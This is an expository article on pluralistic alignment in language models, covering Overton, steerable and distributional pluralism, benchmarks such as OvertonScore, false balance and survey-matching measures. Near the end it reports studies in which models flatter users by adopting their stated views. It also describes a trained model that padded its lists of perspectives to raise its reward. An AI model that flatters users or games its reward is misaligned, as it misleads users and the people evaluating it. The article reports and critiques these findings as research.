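The definition of "reasonable" accepts an answer that passes either of two tests, evidence or public support, and the two can conflict. Suppose a quarter of a country believes the sun goes around the earth. The evidence contradicts this, but a quarter of a country is a significant swath, so the answer is reasonable under a literal reading. A developer can exclude it with an extra rule, but then the developer sets the boundary instead of the public. Evidence seems the better test for whether Richard III had the princes killed,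 and public support for how a city should use its streets.

### One question, three tests

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey by Wu and Bodhwani (2026), applies all three forms to the question "Should the city expand car-free streets?" In its invented example, 50% of residents want to expand them broadly, 30% want to expand them with exemptions, and 20% want to keep current car access.

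Overton pluralism requires a reply that covers all three positions. Distributional pluralism requires the model to give them in the proportions 50:30:20. Steerable pluralism requires a reply that coherently follows a priority the user sets, such as access for people with limited mobility. A system can easily pass one of these tests and fail the other two.

| System | Overton | Steerable | Distributional |
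|---|---|---|---|
| Describes all three positions every time, whatever perspective the user requests | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Argues for one position per reply, in the proportions 50:30:20, and ignores requests for a perspective | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Argues for broad expansion unless the user specifies another perspective, which it then follows faithfully | Fails | Passes | Fails |

The first system fails the distributional test because no resident in the example gave all three answers at once. Sorensen and colleagues accept that one model may not be able to satisfy every definition. They recommend Overton pluralism for advice, steerable pluralism for customization, and distributional pluralism for research that uses a model to stand in for a population, such as testing a survey before sending it to people.

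### Overton pluralism: what share of views does a reply cover?

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, turned the first definition into a measure. For each question,

coverage = (number of views in the window that the reply represents) / (number of views in the window)

A model's OvertonScore is its average coverage over all the questions, so a perfect score is 1.

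To find out which views exist, the team recruited 1,209 people in the United States, chosen to match the population by age, gender, ethnicity and political party. The team used 60 questions, 15 on political issues and 45 on values and everyday life, such as whether soulmates are real. Each participant answered three questions in their own words. For each question, they also rated from 1 to 5 how fully each of eight models' replies represented their perspective, and voted on at least ten statements by other participants.

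Software then grouped people who had voted alike, and each group counted as one view. A reply covered a view if that group gave the reply an average rating of at least 4 ("mostly represented"). A major strength of this design is that the people who held a view decided whether a reply represented it.

The eight models, all current in early 2025, averaged 0.39, adjusted for question difficulty. Their scores ranged only from 0.35 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.42 for DeepSeek V3. If a view counts as covered when any of the eight models covered it, the score rises to 0.69, so even someone who read all eight replies would have missed nearly a third of the views.

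One question was whether the government should impose stricter gun control or protect broad Second Amendment rights. The participants fell into six groups. About 61% wanted stricter laws to reduce violence, and about 5% saw a need for regulation but also affirmed the right to own guns. A reply that represents only these two views has a coverage of 2/6, or 0.33. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also calculate a weighted score, which counts each view in proportion to the number of people who hold it. The weighted coverage is 0.66, because the two groups include about two-thirds of the participants. OpenAI's o4-mini got these scores, and the other seven models got zero.

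### How much weight a rare view should get

The unweighted score counts every group equally, even though some groups were tiny. About 60 people answered each question, and the software sometimes sorted them into more than a dozen groups. On gay conversion therapy, three of the models scored only 0.15 because they covered 2 of 13 groups, although those two groups contained 82% of the participants. The other 11 groups must have had about one person each. On whether Russia is an ally, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.50 because it covered half the groups, but those groups contained only 7% of the participants, or about four people.

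The unweighted score therefore depends partly on how finely the software divides people and on single participants' ratings. The weighted score avoids this problem, but a model can do well on it while leaving out most minority views. The average weighted score was 0.48, so the models also missed many widely held views.

A reply can get a low score even if it includes every view. If it gives six views one sentence each, people may find their own view in it and still rate it a 3 because it omitted their reasons. To reach the threshold of 4, a reply has to make people feel well represented, which is harder than mentioning their position.

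The ranking of models also depended on the topic. On the political questions, o4-mini had the highest coverage, but on the other 45 questions it had the lowest weighted score. In a separate study, people rated o4-mini as one of the most politically slanted models. A model can have high coverage and still seem slanted because seeming neutral is different from representing many people's views, and a bland centrist reply can seem neutral while representing hardly anyone.

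The team later used Gemini 2.5 Pro to predict how participants would rate newer models on the political questions. Grok-4 scored 0.35, GPT-5.1 scored 0.33 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.19, compared with 0.36 for o4-mini. These scores show no sign of progress between those generations, but the predictions are rough, and for Claude 3.7 Sonnet they were 0.10 too high.

### From many replies to one long reply

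Training can lead a model to include different views within a single reply instead of spreading them across separate replies. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) compared the base version of Llama 2 with the chat version Meta built from it. They asked both models 434 disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether the gender pay gap is a myth, and drew five replies to each. GPT-4 classified each reply as "yes", "no", "both" or "other".

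The base model mostly answered either yes or no, and its five replies to the same question often disagreed. The chat model presented both sides much more often, and did so consistently. Its replies to the same question shared 36% of their words on average, compared with 17% for the base model. By the definitions above, the chat model had gained Overton pluralism and lost distributional pluralism.

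Lake and colleagues also checked whether the chat model had dropped useful information. On 50 open-ended questions, they compared each chat reply with five replies from the base model. When a base reply contained something the chat reply lacked, GPT-4 usually rated the base reply as unhelpful. Much of the lost variety was therefore irrelevant or low-quality text, and much of the rest was combined into a single long reply.

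This finding helps correct the idea that training simply destroys variety, but it has limits. On the disputed questions, the chat model's replies averaged 412 words and the base model's only 37, so readers had to read much more to get both sides. We also can't tell from a count of "both" answers whether a reply covers six views on gun control. The experiment used a small model from 2023, so it describes how this shift can happen, not how current models behave.

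### Training a model to cover more views

Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, made coverage part of the training reward. Their data consist of social situations, each with at least five perspectives on it. The model learns to list perspectives and then summarize them in ordinary prose. Its reward is

R = 1.5 × coverage + 0.3 × uniqueness + format

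Coverage is the share of the reference perspectives that the model's list matches. The software pairs each listed perspective with at most one reference perspective, so that a vague sentence can't match several. Uniqueness is the share of the listed perspectives that are distinct. The format term adds at most 0.2 for a well-structured reply.

Removing the uniqueness term barely changed coverage, but the model's replies kept getting longer during training. With the term, their length stabilized. The model had apparently been padding its lists to match more references.

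The team's own test measures how strongly a reply implies the reference perspectives. A trained model with 8 billion parameters averaged 47.2 on it, while the much larger GPT-5.4, prompted for several perspectives, averaged 39.2. On questions from Poole-Dayan and colleagues' benchmark, with an AI judge, GPT-5.4 scored 0.44 and the trained model 0.43. The small model had scored only 0.34 there with prompting instead of training. Training therefore helped on unfamiliar questions too, but part of the small model's lead on the team's own test probably came from learning what its reference perspectives were like.

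### Who decides which views are reasonable?

A language model wrote the original perspectives in the references that Fu and colleagues call "human", and people reviewed them. The team acknowledges that these references may favor the values of majority groups. A view that the language model didn't generate can't earn any reward.

In *DEBATEQA*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected 2,941 debatable questions and searched for documents on web domains they considered trustworthy, such as those ending in .edu, .gov and .org. GPT-4 extracted points of view from these documents, and three people checked that the documents supported them. This method excludes views that appear only on social media, but it also excludes views common among people who seldom write for the sites that were searched.

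Poole-Dayan and colleagues let participants supply the views, which best fits the definition of "reasonable". But all their participants lived in the United States, and the team didn't remove views for being false or hateful. Each of these methods would produce a different window for the same question, so a model's coverage always depends on who supplied the views.

Ratto, Moturu and Silver (2026), in *Socially Grounded Agentic AI*, object that a list of views also doesn't show where they come from. In a hospital, a clinician, an administrator and a patient advocate have different duties and rely on different evidence. Ratto and colleagues propose that a system label each view with the role it comes from. This would help a patient who wants to know why the administrator disagrees with the clinician, although somebody still has to choose the roles.

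### False balance

A reply that covers every view can make a weak one look as strong as the others. Xu and colleagues illustrate their method with the question of how crop circles form. Their example has two points of view, that natural phenomena cause some crop circles and that extraterrestrial beings leave them behind. A reply that gave each view a paragraph would score well for diversity but mislead the reader.

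Sorensen and colleagues suggest that a reply should state how much support or certainty each answer has. On gun control, it could say that most participants in one survey wanted stricter laws and then explain the less common positions. The reply has to make clear whether it is reporting popular support or evidence, since the evidence that aliens make crop circles would be no stronger if half the public believed it.

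Measures can discourage false balance by penalizing views that don't belong. Wu and Bodhwani propose pairing coverage with validity:

validity = (number of views in the reply that belong to the window) / (number of views in the reply)

If a reply gives all six views that people hold on gun control and six more that nobody holds, its coverage is 1 and its validity is 0.5. OvertonScore measures only coverage, so it doesn't penalize the six extra views. Fu and colleagues' reward doesn't penalize them either if they are distinct, because a distinct view that nobody holds lowers neither coverage nor uniqueness.

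### Steerable pluralism: conditioning on a group, a value or a role

A user or developer can steer a model by adding a condition to the request, giving it examples of a person's past choices, or training it on data from a particular group. The condition might specify a group ("answer as people in Japan would"), a value ("put personal freedom first") or a role ("advise me as a union representative").

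What counts as a faithful answer depends on the condition. A strict ethical theory may allow only one answer to a moral dilemma. A group usually contains people who disagree, so a faithful reply has to reflect a range of answers or how common each answer is. A role comes with duties that may differ from its holder's personal opinions.

A model that changes its answer when someone adds a condition isn't necessarily faithful to the condition. Wu and Bodhwani therefore compare the model with real data from the group, before and after steering:

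improvement = D(default answers, group's answers) − D(steered answers, group's answers)

where D is any measure of the distance between two distributions. Suppose that 60% of a city's cyclists support car-free streets, and that the model supports them in 50% of its replies by default. Told to answer as a cyclist, it supports them 95% of the time. The model has moved in the right direction, but its distance from the cyclists has grown from 10 percentage points to 35. The improvement is −25 points, because the model has produced a caricature.

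### What a model needs to know about a person

While developing their automatic judge, Poole-Dayan and colleagues ran an experiment that also tests how well models adopt a specified perspective. They gave each model information about a participant and asked it to predict that person's rating, from 1 to 5, of how well a reply represented them. The table shows results for two of the four models, on 250 ratings from a pilot study.

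| Information about the person | Gemini 2.5 Pro: exact predictions | Gemini 2.5 Pro: average error | GPT-4.1 mini: exact predictions | GPT-4.1 mini: average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, ethnicity and political affiliation | 22% | 1.38 | 26% | 1.10 |
| The person's own written view | 35% | 1.05 | 34% | 0.94 |
| The person's ratings of seven other replies to the question | 59% | 0.59 | 59% | 0.54 |

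When Gemini 2.5 Pro knew only the person's demographics, it did hardly better than random guessing, which would be exactly right 20% of the time. All but the smallest of the four models made smaller errors when given the person's own words than when given their demographics.

The seven ratings helped most, but most of the benefit may have come from knowing how generously the person rated replies to that question, rather than from learning the person's perspective. In the main study, Gemini's average error was 0.66 when it had both the ratings and the written view, compared with 0.70 from simply averaging the person's seven other ratings.

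The experiment concerns individuals, so it can't show how well a model would represent a whole group. It does suggest that a demographic label is a poor substitute for asking people what they think. Poole-Dayan and colleagues cite two earlier results that fit this. Descriptions of people's values predicted their ratings better than demographics did, and telling a model to represent a particular population could lead to harmful stereotypes.

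### Stereotypes and flattery

A short label can lead to stereotyping because the model has to fill in whatever the label leaves out. A model told to speak as a wheelchair user might answer as if all wheelchair users want to keep cars on every street, although some might prefer wider sidewalks and less traffic. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad attributes can oversimplify people, and suggest that evaluators sometimes test combinations of attributes. Wu and Bodhwani also suggest including questions on which the groups barely differ. If the model gives the groups different answers to those questions, it is inventing the difference.

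Someone also has to decide which perspectives a model may adopt, which raises the same problem as defining "reasonable" answers. Sorensen and colleagues would let developers exclude some perspectives, such as hate speech, and have models follow many others.

A model that is easy to steer may also flatter its users. Suppose a user writes, "I think car-free streets are a terrible idea. Should the city expand them?" The user has revealed a belief but hasn't asked for an argument from that perspective. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) compared models' replies with the range of claims people had made in natural discussions. It found that models covered less of that range once a user revealed a belief.

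Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that measures that pool a model's answers to many users can miss this failure. Suppose that 100 residents, split 50:30:20 among three positions on car-free streets, each tell the model their opinion, and it agrees with each of them. Taken together, its replies match the residents' opinions exactly, but no resident has heard a view from the model that they did not already hold.

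Vishwarupe and colleagues want a model to state the limits of any view, to point out when the user's view conflicts with other reasonable ones, and to change its position only for good reasons. In their small test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o tended to follow the user's view on contested questions and were poor at revising their positions on principled grounds. They acknowledge that what counts as "principled" is open to dispute.

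We can distinguish steering from flattery fairly well by looking at what the user requested. A one-sided reply is faithful if the user asks for the strongest case against car-free streets, but if the user asks whether the city should expand them, the model should still mention the other positions.

### Distributional pluralism: matching survey shares

Surveys provide a natural test of distributional pluralism, because they record how often people choose each answer. Sorensen and colleagues compared models with the answers of people in Japan and the United States to multiple-choice questions from international opinion surveys. They used the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is based on the average of the two distributions, M = (P + Q) / 2:

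distance = √(½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M))

KL is the same divergence used in the penalty for reward training. The distance is zero when the distributions match and grows as they become more different. The table compares each model before and after its developer trained it to be a helpful assistant.

| Model | Distance from Japan, before | Distance from Japan, after | Distance from US, before | Distance from US, after |
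|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| GPT-3 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.42 |

Training moved every model further from both countries, although GPT-3 hardly changed. It also made the models concentrate on fewer answers. Even before this training, each model was further from either country than the countries were from each other, which was only 0.26. On a personality questionnaire, GPT-3 moved closer to people's answers, but the team advised caution because OpenAI had not disclosed how the two versions were related. These models are several generations old, so the table is evidence about the effect of training, not about today's chatbots.

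The result of such a test also depends on how the evaluator obtains the model's distribution. The evaluator can read the probabilities the model assigns to the options, sample many answers, or ask the model to estimate the percentages. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) cites earlier work in which models were generally better at stating what share of a population gives each answer than at reproducing those shares in their own answers. A model may therefore correctly state that opinion is split 50:30:20 and still give the most popular answer every time.

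A small overall distance can also hide a missing answer. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares:

TV = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, people choose three answers in the proportions 70%, 20% and 10%, and a model gives them in the proportions 70%, 30% and 0%. The distance between the two distributions is only 0.1, but the model never gives the third answer, which one person in ten chose.

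### Do models reach as far as people do?

Stories don't have a fixed list of answers as surveys do, so Yang and colleagues measured how much of the range of human writing a model reaches. They split human responses to a task equally into a reference sample and a comparison sample, and collected the same number of responses from a model. They turned every response into an embedding. A response in the reference sample counts as covered if at least one of the model's responses lies within a set distance of it. Running the same test with the comparison sample in place of the model's responses shows how much of the reference sample another group of people would cover.

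In the paper's illustration, people suggest four uses for a rope: lassoing cattle, lassoing cows and steers, making a swing, and wearing it as a belt. A model's answers are lassoing cattle, making a swing, and using the rope as a lash. These cover three of the four human responses, because the cattle answer is close to both lassoing responses. Two of the model's three answers fall within the human range.

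The team tested five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on three tasks, at temperatures of 0.3 and 1.0.

| Task | Covered by models | Covered by other people | Models' responses within the human range | Other people's responses within the human range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses for everyday objects | 35.2% | 88.9% | 94.4% | 90.0% |
| Words as unrelated as possible | 38.6% | 89.4% | 97.7% | 93.0% |
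| Harry Potter fan fiction | 46.7% | 88.5% | 96.6% | 89.9% |

The models' responses stayed within the human range more often than other people's did, but they covered at most about half as much of it. They were especially likely to miss unusual responses. In the fan fiction, the passages one model covered were more likely to have characters, settings and dialogue typical of the original books, while those it missed were more likely to bring in characters from other fictional worlds or use fragmentary prose. When the models' responses were pooled, each added model increased coverage by less, and the whole pool still covered less than a single sample of people did.

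The low temperature accounts for part of the gap. At a temperature of 1.0, coverage was 50% to 55%, depending on the task. The gap also depends on how close two responses must be to count as a match. The models covered 21% to 36% as much as people did under a stricter rule, and 60% to 70% as much under a looser one. They covered less than people did in every case, but the team tested no leading commercial model.

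Yang and colleagues present this as a measure of distributional pluralism, but it ignores how often each kind of response occurs. A model could cover every human response and still write 90% of its stories about the same character. The measure also gives as much credit for covering a badly written passage as a good one. It is best treated as a test of range and used alongside a comparison of frequencies and a measure of quality.

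### A perfect match that is wrong about everyone

A model can match a population's overall preferences perfectly and still make large errors about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size who choose between options A and B. In the first group, 80% prefer A, and in the second, 20% do. The model in their example reverses these figures but still matches the overall population, in which 50% prefer A.

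| | People who prefer A | Model's estimate | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 80% | 20% | 0.6 |
| Second group | 20% | 80% | 0.6 |
| Both groups together | 50% | 50% | 0 |

This model is safe to use for predicting how the whole population would vote. But if a city council asks it what the first group wants, the answer will be badly wrong, and a test on the whole population would not have revealed the error. An evaluator who wants to make claims about groups has to test each group separately.

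### Copying a population's prejudices

Distributional pluralism requires a model to give harmful answers as often as people do. If 15% of landlords in a survey say they would refuse to rent to immigrants, a model that matches the survey will say the same in 15% of its replies. Ratto and colleagues add that inequality can shape the distribution, because some people had less chance to be heard when researchers collected the data. A model that matches the data will also underrepresent those people.

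Whether this is a fault depends on the use. A researcher who wants to predict discrimination in the housing market needs the 15%, because removing it would make the prediction too optimistic. A landlord who asks a chatbot for advice should never get that answer, no matter how many other landlords would give it.

Sorensen and colleagues suggest limiting the distribution to reasonable answers. If the developer removes the discriminatory answer and scales up the rest, an answer that 34% of landlords gave would make up 40% of the model's replies. The model would no longer match the population, and the developer would have decided which opinions count. Ratto and colleagues would go further and let systems give more weight to expertise or to fairness between groups, as long as users can see whose views went into the result. They accept that these are policy choices that can't be settled with statistics.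 That seems right, so a developer should state whether a model is meant to describe what people think or to improve on it.

### Choosing the reference population

All three forms need a reference population, the people whose judgments decide whether a system has succeeded. Overton pluralism needs people to say which views are reasonable, steerable pluralism needs people who know the specified perspective, and distributional pluralism needs people whose answers the model should match. Sorensen and colleagues ask whom a general chatbot such as ChatGPT should match but don't claim to have an answer. For many open-ended questions, nobody has collected data on how often people give each answer.

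Wu and Bodhwani sort reference populations into three kinds: a population taken as a whole, countries or regions that an evaluator compares, and subgroups such as women over 60. Narrower groups can reveal differences that an average hides, but each has fewer respondents, so the estimates are less precise. With 1,000 respondents, an estimate that 50% hold some view has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. If an evaluator divides the same people into five age bands, two genders and five religions, each of the 50 groups has about 20 people, and the standard error rises to about 11 points. A model could then seem to misrepresent a group because the survey estimate for that group is inaccurate.

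The survey covers 70 works available by October 14, 2026. Of these, 29 stated both a form of pluralism and a real group of people to compare the model with. Some tested several combinations, so the table has 38 cases.

| | Whole population | Country or region | Subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Steerable | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Distributional | 3 | 10 | 5 |

Wu and Bodhwani do not claim that their list is complete, and the counts depend on their rules for including a work. The gap for steerable pluralism is partly a matter of definition, because steering a model usually means directing it toward something narrower than everyone. The two gaps for Overton pluralism matter more. None of the works tested whether a reply covers the views that people in a particular country or subgroup consider reasonable.

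Wu and Bodhwani propose a benchmark to fill these gaps. Researchers would ask several well-sampled groups the same contested question, collect the positions people suggest, and then ask each group which positions are defensible. For car-free streets, they might find that shopkeepers, cyclists and wheelchair users all consider expansion with exemptions defensible, while only shopkeepers consider it defensible to keep the current access. A chatbot could then tell a resident which positions people across the city find defensible and which only some groups do.
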